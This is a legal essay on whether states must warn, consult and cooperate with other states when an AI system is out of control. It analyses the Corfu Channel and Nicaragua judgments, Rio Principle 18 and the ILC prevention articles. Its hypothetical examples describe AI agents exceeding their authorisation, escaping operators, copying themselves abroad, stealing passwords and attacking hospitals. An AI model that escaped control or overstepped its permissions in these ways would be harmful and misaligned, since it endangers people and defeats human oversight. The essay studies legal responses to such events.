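# The duty of states to warn, consult and cooperate when an AI system is out of control

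## What are the duties to warn, consult and cooperate, and why might AI trigger them?

International law obliges states, in some circumstances, to warn other states of a danger they know about, to consult the states at risk, and to cooperate with them in containing the harm. These duties developed in response to sea mines, river works, industrial accidents and nuclear disasters. States owe them to one another, though a company may have a separate duty to warn under national law.

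Suppose a company has launched an AI system, and its government learns that the system is acting on computers in other countries without anyone's permission. The company wants another day to investigate, and nobody has a full list of the machines involved. The government must decide whom it is obliged to tell, how soon, and what else it owes them. In legal terms, the government's country is the state of origin, which means that the source of the danger is on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control. A state that the danger harms, or is likely to harm, is an affected state.

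### What counts as uncontrolled AI activity

Uncontrolled AI activity means actions by an AI system that its operator did not authorise or cannot stop. The operator is whoever runs the system, usually a company and sometimes a government agency. Most of the worry concerns agents, which are programs built on an AI model that work towards a goal over many steps, running code, logging in to services and sending messages. Either condition is enough, so the definition covers an agent that breaks into a server against its instructions, even if an engineer can stop it with one command, and an agent that began with full permission but can no longer be stopped. It does not cover a criminal using an AI tool to attack a foreign bank, because the tool is doing what its operator wants.

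In the mildest case, an agent exceeds its task but its operator can still stop it. A firm might tell an agent to test its own network's defences, and the agent might use a saved password to enter a supplier's server abroad. An engineer notices after forty minutes and shuts the agent down. Little remains to contain, but the agent may have stolen a password or altered a file, and the supplier may not find out unless someone tells it.

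Warning other states is harder when the operator has lost track of the agent. The agent is still running, perhaps on rented computers under an account that nobody at the firm monitors, but the operator cannot tell where it is or what it is doing. The government can report that a danger exists but may not know which countries to warn.

An AI system might also copy itself to new machines. An AI model is in practice a large file of numbers and the software that runs it, and a system with enough access could place both on another server and start again there. Shutting down the original would not stop the copies. If copies are running in other countries, the state of origin has no legal power to order data centres there to shut them down. Warning those countries is then part of stopping the system, as well as a way to limit the damage.

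### Where the duties come from

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it, and only on the matters it covers. Article 28 of the UN Watercourses Convention, for instance, requires a state that shares a river to notify other potentially affected states of an emergency that begins on its territory. That duty would not apply if a runaway AI agent locked another country's hospital computers. Where no treaty covers a danger, lawyers usually turn to customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

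The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) set out the test for a customary rule. The UN General Assembly resolution *Identification of customary international law* brought them to the attention of states. A lawyer must find evidence for each of two elements. The first is a general practice, meaning that states actually behave this way. The second is *opinio juris*, meaning that states follow the practice because they believe the law requires it. Governments send condolences after an earthquake, but this is only a usage because nobody thinks the law demands it. If states believe something ought to be the law but do not practise it, their belief is only an aspiration.

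The United Nations commentary gives extra weight to practice that burdens a state or goes against its clear interests. By that measure, a government that tells its rivals about an embarrassing failure at one of its own leading AI companies supplies better evidence of a duty to warn than a government that circulates a report on somebody else's failure. Companies' own conduct does not count as practice. If an AI developer emails a foreign victim, the email does not help create custom, although governments' reactions to it may help show what they think the law is.

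Whether states have a customary duty to warn each other about a runaway AI system depends largely on how the question is framed. They can hardly have a settled custom of warning about such systems specifically, since they have had so little time to form one. The case is a good deal stronger if the question is whether they have a custom of warning each other about grave dangers in general, and whether a runaway AI system is such a danger. The United Nations conclusions leave some room for this second approach, because they allow a measure of deduction, "to be employed with caution", from broader rules that themselves rest on practice and acceptance. A sceptic will answer that the broader rule itself still needs proof, since states that accepted a duty to warn about floods and reactor accidents did not thereby accept a duty to warn about everything.

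Court judgments help to settle such arguments. A judgment of the International Court of Justice formally binds only the parties to the case, but lawyers treat the court's findings on custom as strong evidence. The duty to warn gets much of its authority from the court's 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case.

Non-binding texts may also record custom. The most important one here is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), or the prevention articles. The commission consists of legal experts elected by the General Assembly to codify and develop international law. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the commission's special rapporteur, the member in charge of the topic, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the Assembly "took note" of the articles. The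 United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, an index page last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. An article therefore binds states only as far as it matches custom or a treaty they have joined. Lawyers still consult the articles because they are the most careful written version of what custom may require.

### The no-harm rule and due diligence

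The specific duties rest on the rule that a state must prevent activities on its territory, or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control, from causing significant harm in other states. The International Law Commission defines "significant" as more than detectable but less than serious or substantial, with a real and measurable detriment to something like health, industry, property or the environment. Risk combines probability with magnitude, so the rule covers both likely harm of moderate size and unlikely disasters. The test is whether a properly informed observer would have seen the danger, even if the operator missed it. An activity can also start out safe and become risky later, as a sound reservoir does after an earthquake. The same seems to apply to an AI model that passed its tests and then turned out to have a dangerous ability. An important limit for AI is that the Commission's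 prevention articles cover only harm that comes about through an activity's physical consequences, and lawyers dispute whether the wider customary rule has the same limit.

The rule requires due diligence, which means that a state must make reasonable efforts to prevent harm to other states but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. The International Law Commission sets the standard as the care expected of a good government, which has laws and an administration with the means to monitor dangerous activities and enforce those laws. A state must regulate these activities even when others run them. The standard is higher for more dangerous activities and for richer states, and it requires governments to keep up with changes in technology. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists the factors that make the standard vary: knowledge of the risk, capacity to act, control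 over the source, the degree of risk, the severity of the potential harm, and the vulnerability of those whom the duty protects.

In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply due diligence directly to AI. They treat it as a standard of conduct found in many separate obligations, so the question is always what a state had to be diligent about. Two of those obligations are general: the no-harm rule, and the rule they take from *Corfu Channel* that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. They argue that both cover AI because international obligations apply to whatever technology states develop and use.

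The chapter dates from July 2021, though, and its examples are facial recognition, disinformation campaigns and autonomous weapons. In most of these, a person or government has chosen to use the system on somebody. With uncontrolled AI activity, perhaps nobody made such a choice, and it is debatable whether an intrusion that no human intended is an "act contrary to the rights of other states". The no-harm rule avoids this difficulty because it covers harm from lawful activities and requires only a risk of cross-border harm, not a wrongdoer.

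### Warning, consulting and cooperating

A burst pipe in a block of flats shows how the three duties differ. The upstairs tenant gives emergency notification by running down to warn the neighbour below. The two consult when they discuss whether to cut off the water to the whole building now or wait for the plumber. They cooperate when one holds the torch while the other closes the valve in the downstairs cupboard.

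Emergency notification is a warning that a state gives to other states once a danger has arisen or is imminent. The UN Watercourses Convention defines an emergency as a sudden situation that causes, or imminently threatens, serious harm. Article 17 of the prevention articles requires the state of origin to notify the states likely to be affected without delay, by the fastest means it has, and to give them all the relevant information available. The International Law Commission reads "without delay" as immediately upon learning of the emergency. The article does not require the state to finish an investigation before it gives the warning.

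Consultation means good-faith talks with affected states about measures to prevent or limit the harm. Under article 9, any state concerned can ask for them. The state of origin may not treat the talks as a formality, but the other states have no veto. If the talks fail, it may go ahead, provided it takes their interests into account. The drafters had projects such as factories in mind, and most of their commentary concerns whether and how a project should proceed, but it also allows for consultation while an activity is under way. In an AI incident, states might discuss whether to shut down every known copy of a system at once, or to leave one running for a few hours in another country's power grid so that investigators can trace the rest.

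Cooperation is the joint work of prevention and containment, and it lasts longer than a warning. Article 4 requires the state of origin and the states likely to be affected to cooperate in good faith, with help from international organisations where necessary. The International Law Commission's practical reason for involving the affected state is that it may know better than anybody where it is most vulnerable. Other states that could help are encouraged to do so but have no legal duty under the articles, which is a problem if the best technical team is in a country that the system has not affected. For rivers, Article 28(3) of the UN Watercourses Convention requires all "practicable measures" against an emergency's effects, meaning those that are feasible, workable and reasonable.

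Prior notification, a separate duty from emergency notification, is notice that a state gives before it authorises a risky activity or lets it begin. In the block of flats, the upstairs tenant gives it by telling the neighbour below that he plans to move the bathroom. Under article 8 of the prevention articles, if a risk assessment shows a risk of significant transboundary harm, the state of origin must send the assessment to the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to authorise the activity. For AI, prior notification would mean telling other governments about a dangerous system before its developer trains or releases it, while emergency notification would mean telling them that the system is out of control.

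A government could well accept the emergency duty but resist the duty under article 8. Six months is a very long time in AI development, and few governments will want to show a rival the risk assessment of an unreleased model. The emergency duty requires much less. A state that has never required any assessment of AI systems has nothing to send under article 8, but the emergency duty could still apply if it learns that a system is spreading.

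### Why a state that caused nothing can still breach the duty

A failure to warn is the state's own conduct, whoever or whatever caused the danger. The emergencies covered by the UN Watercourses Convention include floods, landslides, earthquakes and the breaking up of ice, as well as industrial accidents. A government does not cause an earthquake, but it can still fail to warn other states about a dam that the earthquake has cracked. The International Law Commission also accepts that emergencies may come from natural causes or human conduct, and adds that the measures a state takes in response do not prejudge any claim of liability. A government can therefore give a warning without admitting fault or first settling who was to blame.

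The same reasoning covers private companies, since Coco and Dias hold that the protective duties apply regardless of who causes the harm. If a firm's AI agent escapes, international law does not normally attribute the firm's mistake to the state, but it does attribute what a ministry does in the hours after learning of the escape.

The International Law Commission makes territory the dominant test for deciding which state is responsible for prevention, and where several states have jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply. A country with no AI industry may discover that an escaped AI system has copied itself into one of its data centres and is attacking a third country from there. The host country is a victim of the original escape, but on this reading it is also a state of origin towards the third country and owes it a warning.

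A state has no duty to warn of a danger it did not know of and could not reasonably have known of. Sources disagree about when silence becomes a breach. Coco and Dias argue that a state violates the Corfu Channel principle only if the act against another state's rights takes place, so a government that stayed silent would not have breached the principle if the act never happened. By contrast, the wording of Article 17 suggests that the duty to notify begins when the state learns of the emergency, whether or not the harm has reached anyone.

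## What did the Corfu Channel judgment decide about warning others?

The best-known judicial statement of the duty to warn is in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled on sea mine explosions that had killed British sailors in Albanian waters. The judges never found out who had laid the mines, but they held Albania responsible for the deaths because it knew the mines were there and did not warn the ships.

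### The mines off Saranda

The North Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland, and part of it lies in Albanian waters. The British navy had swept it for mines in October 1944 and checked it again in early 1945, so sailors treated it as safe. On 15 May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired at two British cruisers for twelve minutes without hitting them, and Albania insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass. Britain replied that ships have a right of innocent passage, meaning peaceful transit that does not threaten the coastal state. It added that its ships would return fire in future.

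On 22 October Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers north through the channel, partly to see how Albania would react. Outside the Bay of Saranda the destroyer Saumarez struck a mine. The other destroyer, Volage, took her in tow and struck another mine. Britain put the toll at 44 dead and 42 injured, but the ICJ's unofficial summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives 45 dead. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut twenty-two moored mines in the same stretch of water. The nearest lay 500 metres from the Albanian shore.

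The UN Security Council recommended that the two governments take the dispute to the ICJ. The governments agreed to ask the court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty.

### How the court established that Albania knew

Britain never formally dropped its claim that Albania had laid the mines itself, but it offered no evidence, and Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain tried harder to show that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen sailors load mines onto two ships, which left port around 18 October. The ICJ held that this evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge and concluded that the minelayers were unknown.

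Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The court would not presume this from the location of the minefield. A state does not necessarily know of every unlawful act on its territory, and its control over the territory does not oblige it to prove its innocence. But a victim usually cannot collect evidence in territory that another state controls, so the court allowed it "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

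Albania's behaviour was part of the evidence that it knew about the mines. Its government watched the channel closely, and the officer standing in as coastal commander just before the explosions had orders that lookouts report every movement to him. After the British sweep in November, Albania sent the United Nations two telegrams protesting about the British ships. It did not protest about the mines in either, although anyone who laid them without its consent had seriously violated its sovereignty. Greece set up a commission to look into the explosions, but Albania did not. The ICJ thought these omissions made sense only if Albania knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

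The rest of the evidence concerned the view from the shore. Naval experts appointed by the ICJ calculated that the minelayers would have spent two to two and a half hours in waters that Albanian posts overlooked. In January 1949 the experts went to Saranda and tested whether people on shore would notice a blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. Observers at St George's Monastery, the site of one of the lookout posts, saw and heard the ship, and could still make it out at about 1,900 metres. The experts reported that coastguards keeping a normal lookout in normal weather must have noticed the operation. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

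The court found that Albania actually knew about the minefield. It did not rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what a state should have known in the circumstances, whether or not it did.

### What Albania should have done in two hours

Albania's own lawyer accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had learned of the minelaying in time to warn the ships. The ICJ held that Albania had a duty to notify shipping in general of the minefield in its waters and to warn the British ships directly as they approached it.

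Since nobody could say exactly when the mines were laid, the ICJ also considered the latest possible date, the night before the explosions. Albania would then have found it difficult, perhaps impossible, to notify the shipping of all states in time. But a lookout had reported the British ships to the commander of the coastal defences at about 13.00, and Saumarez did not strike the mine until 14.53 at the earliest. The court found that it would have been "perfectly possible" to warn the ships in the nearly two hours between. The Albanian authorities had attempted nothing, and the court held that these "grave omissions" made Albania responsible for the explosions, the damage and the deaths.

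A state's duty to warn depends on how much time it has. If it learns of a danger too late to warn everyone, it must still warn those it can see approaching the danger. The court also considered what the officers on the coast could have done, without asking whether ministers in Tirana would have had time to approve a message.

### The votes, the dissents and the compensation

The ICJ held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. Judge Zoričić disputed the finding that Albania knew about the minelaying. He said the experts had assumed normal weather and three working lookout posts, although the weather on the night in question was unknown and nobody had proved that the post at Denta Point existed. He argued that lookouts at the other two posts would at most have seen ships go by, and that there was no evidence they should have realised the ships were about to lay mines. He also thought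 it unsafe to read much into the conduct of a new government with no experience of diplomacy.

In an ICJ dissent (1949), Judge Winiarski similarly doubted that people in the town of Saranda would have recognised a minelaying operation at night if the crews had taken elementary precautions. In another ICJ dissent (1949), Judge Ečer, whom Albania had nominated for the case, could not believe that Albania meant to attack British ships or let somebody else do so, because it was trying to establish diplomatic relations with Britain.

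Zoričić's point about the lookouts is the most damaging of these. The majority conceded that the post at Denta Point was unproven and relied on the experts' view that the remaining posts would have seen the minelayers. But lookouts could have seen the ships without understanding what they were doing, so the majority also had to rely on Albania's odd behaviour afterwards to conclude that it knew about the minelaying. None of this casts doubt on the duty itself, since Zoričić disputed the proof that Albania knew.

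The ICJ fixed the compensation on 15 December, in a separate judgment also called *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). By twelve votes to two, it awarded Britain the full £843,947 it claimed: £700,087 for the loss of Saumarez, £93,812 for the damage to Volage, and £50,048 for the deaths and injuries. The court's experts had valued the loss of Saumarez at £716,780, but the court could not award more than Britain had asked for. Albania disputed the court's power to set a sum and stayed away from the hearing. It left the award unpaid, and the two countries settled the matter only in 1996.

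The court did not reduce the compensation to account for the unknown minelayers' role. Albania owed the full cost of a destroyer even though no one had proved that it laid the mines. The size of that award is a reason for governments not to treat a missed warning as a minor procedural lapse.

The ICJ held by fourteen votes to two that Britain's October passage was lawful. Judge Azevedo objected in his dissent (1949) that if Britain wanted to test whether Albania's behaviour had improved, it should have told Albania about the test. But the court held unanimously that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty in November, when it swept the mines from Albanian waters against Albania's clearly expressed wish. Britain had argued that it needed to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them. The court accepted Albania's "complete failure to carry out its duties" as an extenuating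 circumstance, but not as a justification.

### The three grounds for the duty

Britain had relied partly on Hague Convention VIII of 1907, a treaty on submarine mines. The ICJ set the treaty aside because it applies in wartime. The court instead based Albania's obligations on "certain general and well-recognized principles". It named three, without explaining any of them at length.

The Court first relied on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". It seems to have reasoned that if states at war must take care not to blow up peaceful ships, a state at peace must at least warn a crew heading for a mine. This ground protects people because their lives are in danger, regardless of whose territory they are in.

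Freedom of maritime communication means that ships may use the sea routes between countries. The ICJ found elsewhere in the judgment that the North Corfu Channel was an international highway, because it connects two parts of the high seas and ships of many countries used it. In twenty-one months in 1936 and 1937, 2,884 ships called at the port of Corfu just before or after passing through the channel. Albania could not lawfully close such a route in peacetime, and an unannounced minefield is an especially dangerous way to close one.

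The last of the ICJ's three grounds was that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Coco and Dias apply this rule to AI, calling it the Corfu Channel principle. It is the widest of the three grounds because it protects other states' rights in general, whether or not a ship or a human life is involved. Its main limit is that it covers only what a state knowingly allows.

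The court did not say whether any one of these grounds would have been enough on its own. It did not need to, because all of them applied in *Corfu Channel*.

### The mine warnings in Nicaragua v. United States

The court returned to the duty to warn in 1986, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (*Nicaragua v. United States*). In early 1984, people working for a United States government agency had laid mines in or near three Nicaraguan ports. The explosions injured people and damaged ships, and the United States never officially warned shipping about the mines. Laying mines in another state's waters in peacetime was itself unlawful, and the court held, by fourteen votes to one, that the failure to warn was a separate breach of customary international law.

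The court reached this conclusion by drawing on the 1907 convention, which it had not relied on in *Corfu Channel*. It observed that even states at war must notify shipping of mined areas as soon as military needs permit. A state that lays mines in peacetime where foreign ships have a right to sail, and gives no warning, breaches the humanitarian principles behind the convention. The court described those principles by quoting its 1949 words about "elementary considerations of humanity".

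So considerations of humanity could support a duty to warn without the Corfu Channel principle, since the mines in *Nicaragua* were far from United States territory. The judgment also made clear that a state must warn about a danger it has created itself, as well as one that others have left in its waters. It did not extend the duty to any new kind of danger. The court also applied the phrase "elementary considerations of humanity" on land, to the Geneva Conventions' minimum standards for people caught up in armed conflict, but those standards concern how people are treated and have little to do with warnings.

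### The narrow reading and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, *Corfu Channel* requires a state to warn of mines, or something very like them, that endanger lives on a sea route which foreign ships have a right to use. The best argument for this reading is that the judges had little to decide. Albania's lawyer had conceded that a state with timely knowledge must warn, so nobody tested how far the duty went. The ICJ also cited no examples of states warning one another, which a lawyer would now want as evidence of customary law. The three grounds can be read together as explaining why these particular ships were owed a warning. When the court could have stated a wider duty in *Nicaragua*, it again spoke of mines and shipping.

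A defender of the narrow reading can also argue that if states had to warn one another about every known threat to each other's rights, a government that learned of a cigarette-smuggling ring on its territory might owe its neighbour a warning. Governments do pass on such tips, but they tend to treat them as favours.

On the broad reading, a state must warn others of any danger on its territory that it knows threatens their rights. The best argument for this reading is the ICJ's choice of grounds. The 1907 convention contained a rule about mines, and the court could have held that a similar rule applies in peacetime. It relied instead on principles that it presented as general, and stated one of them as an obligation of "every State". That principle does not mention the sea, weapons or danger to life. Judges usually state a principle more broadly than the dispute before them so that it can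 govern later ones.

Some lawyers have read the judgment this way. The headnote to a law report, *Corfu Channel Case* (1949), lists an "obligation to give notice of dangers threatening foreign states" separately from the obligation to notify the existence of minefields. A headnote has no legal authority, but the editors evidently thought the case stood for more than a rule about mines. *Duty to Notify an Impending Disaster on Earth and in Outer Space* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2025) starts from *Corfu Channel* and describes the obligations of a state where cross-border harm originates as well established. Judge Alvarez, who agreed with the judgment, would have gone further. In his individual opinion, which appears in Justia's *Corfu Channel Case (United Kingdom v. Albania)*, he wrote that the court's functions include modifying the law to suit present conditions. He was writing only for himself,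 though, and a sceptic could reply that if a court has to modernise a duty before it applies, the duty is not yet law.

The broad reading also claims slightly more than the words support. The Corfu Channel principle forbids a state to let its territory be used against others, and a warning is only one way of complying. A warning mattered so much in 1946 because Albania could hardly have cleared a minefield in two hours, while a signal to the ships might have saved them. The judgment seems to fit a position between the two readings, in which a state must warn another when it knows that its territory is being used against the other's rights and a warning could prevent or reduce the harm. This duty would extend beyond the sea, but it would not require governments to report every smuggler.

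### Applying the judgment to an AI system

Suppose an AI agent has escaped from a company's servers and is locking hospital computers in another country, and the company's government knows it. Under the strictest narrow reading, the government has no duty to warn because no ship or strait is involved. That seems hard to defend when patients may die, since considerations of humanity are not specific to the sea, and *Nicaragua* shows that they can support a duty to warn without the Corfu Channel principle. Someone who reads the judgment narrowly, but less strictly, could accept that the government must warn the affected state.

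If the same agent is copying customer records from a foreign retailer, nobody's life is in danger, so considerations of humanity don't apply. The freedom of maritime communication is also hard to extend to the internet. In 1949 the ICJ could rely on a right of passage through international straits that it considered generally recognised, and it is difficult to name an equivalent right for data. That leaves the Corfu Channel principle, which creates a duty to warn only on the broad reading. Even on that reading, the copying must violate a right of the other state, and lawyers dispute whether harm done through computer networks does so.

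The judgment somewhat clarifies whether an unintended intrusion counts as an "act" under the Corfu Channel principle. The court applied the principle without knowing who had laid the mines or why, so an affected state would not need to identify a culprit first. But somebody had laid the mines on purpose, and a mine explodes without any further human decision. This makes it a fair comparison for an agent released as a weapon, though a poorer one for an agent that a company was trying to keep inside a test.

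Moored mines stay in place, so Albania could have described its minefield once, and ships that knew the position could have stopped or gone round. Because a runaway AI agent has no fixed position, a government warning others about it would have to describe how it gets in, for instance through a stolen password or a flaw in a common program, so that they can shut it out. The government would also have to update the warning as the agent changed its methods.

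The distinction between a general notice and a direct warning applies well to AI agents. A government may need days to work out which countries an agent could reach and what to tell them. But if the company's logs show that the agent is already trying passwords at a named foreign power company, that country is in the position of the British ships, and the government can telephone it at once. The lack of a complete list of targets would not excuse a failure to do so, because Albania's possible inability to notify all shipping did not excuse its failure to warn the ships it could see. If the government has no idea where the agent is going, it can only issue a general notice. The ICJ was prepared to excuse a state for not issuing such a notice when it had only one night, but did not suggest that it would do the same if the state had a week.

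The judgment is hardest to apply when an AI system runs on servers in several countries. In 1946 Albania controlled the water, watched it and gave no warning. But a company's agent might no longer run on the company's own machines, only on rented servers in a second country, from which it is attacking a bank in a third. The host country's territory is being used, but its government may not know. The developer's government knows, but it can argue that the agent is no longer using its territory. *Nicaragua* does not settle whether the developer's government must warn others, because the United States was responsible for laying the mines in that case, whereas here a private company lost control of a program. A lawyer who wanted to establish that duty would have to argue that the agent's escape was itself a use of territory in the developer's country, or rely on the no-harm rule, which also covers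 activities under a state's jurisdiction or control. As Dasgupta and Gupta note, the court did not address states that merely know of a danger that started elsewhere.

The bank's own country might want to break into the rented servers and delete the agent, but the court's ruling against Britain's minesweeping is a discouraging precedent. If the court's reasoning about territorial waters applies to data centres, which is disputed, the host's failure to act would count in the intruding country's favour but would not make the intrusion lawful. It would be safer to tell the host government exactly which servers the agent is using, after which that government could no longer claim not to know.

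## What do Rio Principle 18 and the prevention articles require in an emergency, and do they bind?

The Corfu Channel judgment applied the duty to warn to a single minefield. Two later texts state a general duty to warn of emergencies. Principle 18 of the Rio Declaration, which governments accepted in 1992, covers only harm to the environment. Article 17 of the prevention articles also covers harm to people and property, but legal experts wrote it and governments have never turned it into a treaty. Each text binds states only as far as it matches customary international law.

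### The wording of Principle 18

The Rio Declaration is a list of 27 principles that governments adopted at the UN "Earth Summit" in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It is a political declaration, so no state had to ratify it. Wirth (1995), in *The Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, wrote that there seemed to be as many views of the summit as observers.

In the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), Principle 18 requires states to "immediately" notify other states of natural disasters or "other emergencies" that are likely to produce "sudden harmful effects" on those states' environment. It also calls on the international community to make every effort to help affected states.

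The declaration does not define "immediately". In its ordinary sense, the word means notifying other states without waiting for a company to finish an investigation or for two ministries to agree on a statement, though a government cannot report what it has not yet discovered.

In Principle 18, "other emergencies" follows "natural disasters", so it must include emergencies that people or their machines cause. The principle does not list which emergencies count, and nothing in its wording excludes software. The duty also applies to states in general, not only to the state where the emergency begins. Read literally, it would require a government that learned of a runaway AI system in a third country to warn the states it was likely to harm. The single word "States" is limited support for such a broad duty, and the prevention articles do not go that far.

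Principle 18 requires the harmful effects to be sudden, even if their cause develops slowly. If an AI agent spent three months collecting passwords at water companies and then shut down the pumps at a sewage works in one night, the resulting spill would count. If the agent instead falsified pollution readings so that a river became slightly dirtier every month, Principle 18 would probably not apply. The harm must also be "likely", which rules out remote possibilities, but it need not be significant, so on paper a government would have to report even a small spill.

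For AI, the most important limit of Principle 18 is its restriction to the environment. It covers an emergency in which an agent opens a valve at a chemical works and sends solvent down a river into the next country, but not one in which an agent locks a foreign hospital's records, even if patients die. Principle 18 also protects only the environment "of those States", so it does not cover damage to the high seas.

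Principle 19, as Pemmaraju quotes it, requires states to give "prior and timely notification and relevant information" about activities that may have a significant adverse effect on the environment across a border. They must also consult the states at risk early and in good faith. Principle 19 covers less certain harm than Principle 18, since the activity only "may" have the effect, but the effect must be significant. If a government planned to let an AI system run a chemical works beside a border river, Principle 19 would call for talks with the neighbouring state before the system started, and Principle 18 would call for a warning if it later went wrong.

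### How the prevention articles work together

The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) contain nineteen articles, most of them about what a state does before anything goes wrong. The state must require operators to obtain authorisation for risky activities, and must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm across borders. If the assessment shows a significant risk, the state must notify the states likely to be affected. While the activity is under way, the states concerned exchange information about it. Articles 16 and 17 deal with emergencies, and they apply only to activities within the scope of article 1.

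Article 1 restricts the prevention articles to activities that international law does not prohibit and that risk causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences. Lawyers dispute whether harm done through computer networks meets the requirement of physical consequences. The International Law Commission limited the articles to activities that are not prohibited so that a state at risk could demand precautions without first proving that the activity was unlawful. The state can still claim later that the activity was prohibited. Developing and running an AI model is not in itself unlawful under international law, so it can fall within the articles.

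The Commission considered listing hazardous activities but decided against it. A list would have been incomplete and soon outdated as technology changed, and the risk usually depends on how and where someone carries out the activity. Nobody in 2001 would have thought to list AI agents, but without a list the articles can cover them. The lack of a list also lets a government argue each time that its AI industry does not qualify.

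Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster, but according to the commentary it excludes a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. Suppose experts put the chance that an AI agent will escape and do damage at one in a thousand. The articles would probably cover the agent if it could shut down the electricity supply of several countries, but probably not if it would only disrupt a foreign retailer for a few days. The Commission gave no figures for either probability, so this example is only illustrative.

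The prevention articles define "harm" as harm to persons, property or the environment. They therefore cover the kind of harm caused by an attack on a hospital, although such an attack falls outside Principle 18. The harm can also occur outside the affected state's territory. The Institut de Droit International (2023), an association of international lawyers, points out that the articles cover damage to another state's ships on the high seas. An AI system that disabled a foreign tanker's navigation in mid-ocean could therefore cause harm covered by the articles.

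Once engineers see that an AI system is loose, a properly informed observer would know of the danger, so the system's operation is a risky activity from then on. A company might argue that article 17 still does not apply, because nobody could have foreseen the escape and the activity therefore never involved a "risk". The commentary gives this some support, since a harmful result does not prove that there was a risk beforehand. The argument might excuse the lack of earlier precautions, but it would be a poor excuse for staying silent after the escape was discovered.

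### Preparing for an emergency

Article 16 requires the state of origin to draw up contingency plans, working where appropriate with the states likely to be affected and international organisations. The International Law Commission modelled it on Article 28(4) of the UN Watercourses Convention, which requires states on a shared river to plan jointly when necessary. Under the prevention articles the state of origin has the main responsibility, so a neighbour's lack of interest does not excuse it from having a plan.

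According to the commentary, the plans should include early warning systems. It also recommends national points of contact with the latest means of communication, and suggests that joint commissions of all the states concerned would produce better plans. It lists worker training and monitoring to detect dangers among the safety measures states could agree on.

A comparable plan for AI might require developers to report an escaped system to a particular office at any hour, and give that office current telephone numbers for its foreign counterparts. Without such a plan, a government could lose the first day finding out whom to warn in another country. It would then have trouble complying with article 17, and would arguably have breached article 16 before the emergency began.

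### What a state must send, how fast and to whom

Article 17 requires a state to provide "relevant and available information", which means only what it already has. The commentary contains no general checklist, but for comparison it sets out the detailed list in the treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. For an AI agent, the relevant facts would presumably include how it enters other systems, which accounts and machines it is using, what it has done so far, and what has worked in stopping it. Article 14 lets a state withhold some security and commercial secrets.

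The state must use the fastest means of communication it has, so it must telephone before sending a formal diplomatic note if a call is quicker. Under article 12, the states concerned must keep exchanging information while the activity goes on, and afterwards for as long as they think appropriate. One message on the first evening would not be enough if the agent changed its methods overnight.

The commentary justifies these demands by both the seriousness of the harm and the suddenness of the emergency. An emergency can be sudden and still be expected. The International Law Commission gives the example of a severe weather forecast, which may leave the states concerned some time to prepare. So a government might owe a warning before anything has happened abroad. For example, if logs show that an escaped agent has obtained working passwords for a foreign electricity company but has not used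 them, the emergency is arguably imminent, and the company could still change the passwords.

A danger can also become an emergency gradually. The scholars Tanzi and Arcari, quoted in the commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention, observe that the same situation may at first fall under Article 27, on preventing harmful conditions, and later, if it escalates, under Article 28, on emergencies. An AI incident could easily develop in the same way. An agent that ignores its instructions inside a company's own network is a matter for prevention, but it may be an emergency two hours later.

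The state of origin must warn every state likely to be affected. There may be many such states, and they need not share a border with it. Floods and chemical spills follow rivers, so a government can usually tell from a map which countries to warn. With an AI agent, the list may depend on which countries use a particular piece of software.

Article 17 fits a little awkwardly in a text about prevention, which the commentary describes as the phase before significant harm might occur. The Commission's members disagreed for years about how much of the response to an accident the text should cover. Pemmaraju recounts that Julio Barboza, his predecessor on the topic, proposed an article under which states would make operators contain the harm after an accident. The Commission did not approve it in 1994 but did in 1995.

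### The parallel clauses in treaties

Treaties contain many similar duties, but their reach depends on which states have joined them, as *Customary International Law and the Environment* (2023) notes. The United States has joined neither the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea nor the UN Watercourses Convention. China has joined the Law of the Sea Convention but voted against the Watercourses Convention in 1997. Even if the treaties covered AI, these gaps would matter because many leading AI developers are in these two countries.

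The table compares the main clauses.

| Clause | Who must warn | What danger | Who must receive the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Principle 18 | States in general | A natural disaster or other emergency likely to cause sudden environmental harm | Other states whose environment is at risk |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, Article 198 | A state that becomes aware of the danger | Pollution that has damaged the marine environment or is about to | States it considers likely to be affected, and competent international organisations |
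| UN Watercourses Convention, Article 28 | The state where the emergency originates | A sudden situation that causes or imminently threatens serious harm | Other potentially affected states, and competent international organisations |
| Prevention articles, article 17 | The state of origin | An emergency concerning an activity within the scope of the articles | States likely to be affected |

Article 198 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a state to warn others once it becomes aware of the danger, wherever the pollution began. A coastal state that sees another country's tanker leaking must warn its neighbours. The same approach would suit an AI system that has left its developer's country, because any government might be the first to spot it. The article covers only marine pollution, though, so it would apply if an AI system caused an oil spill but not if one copied itself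 from server to server.

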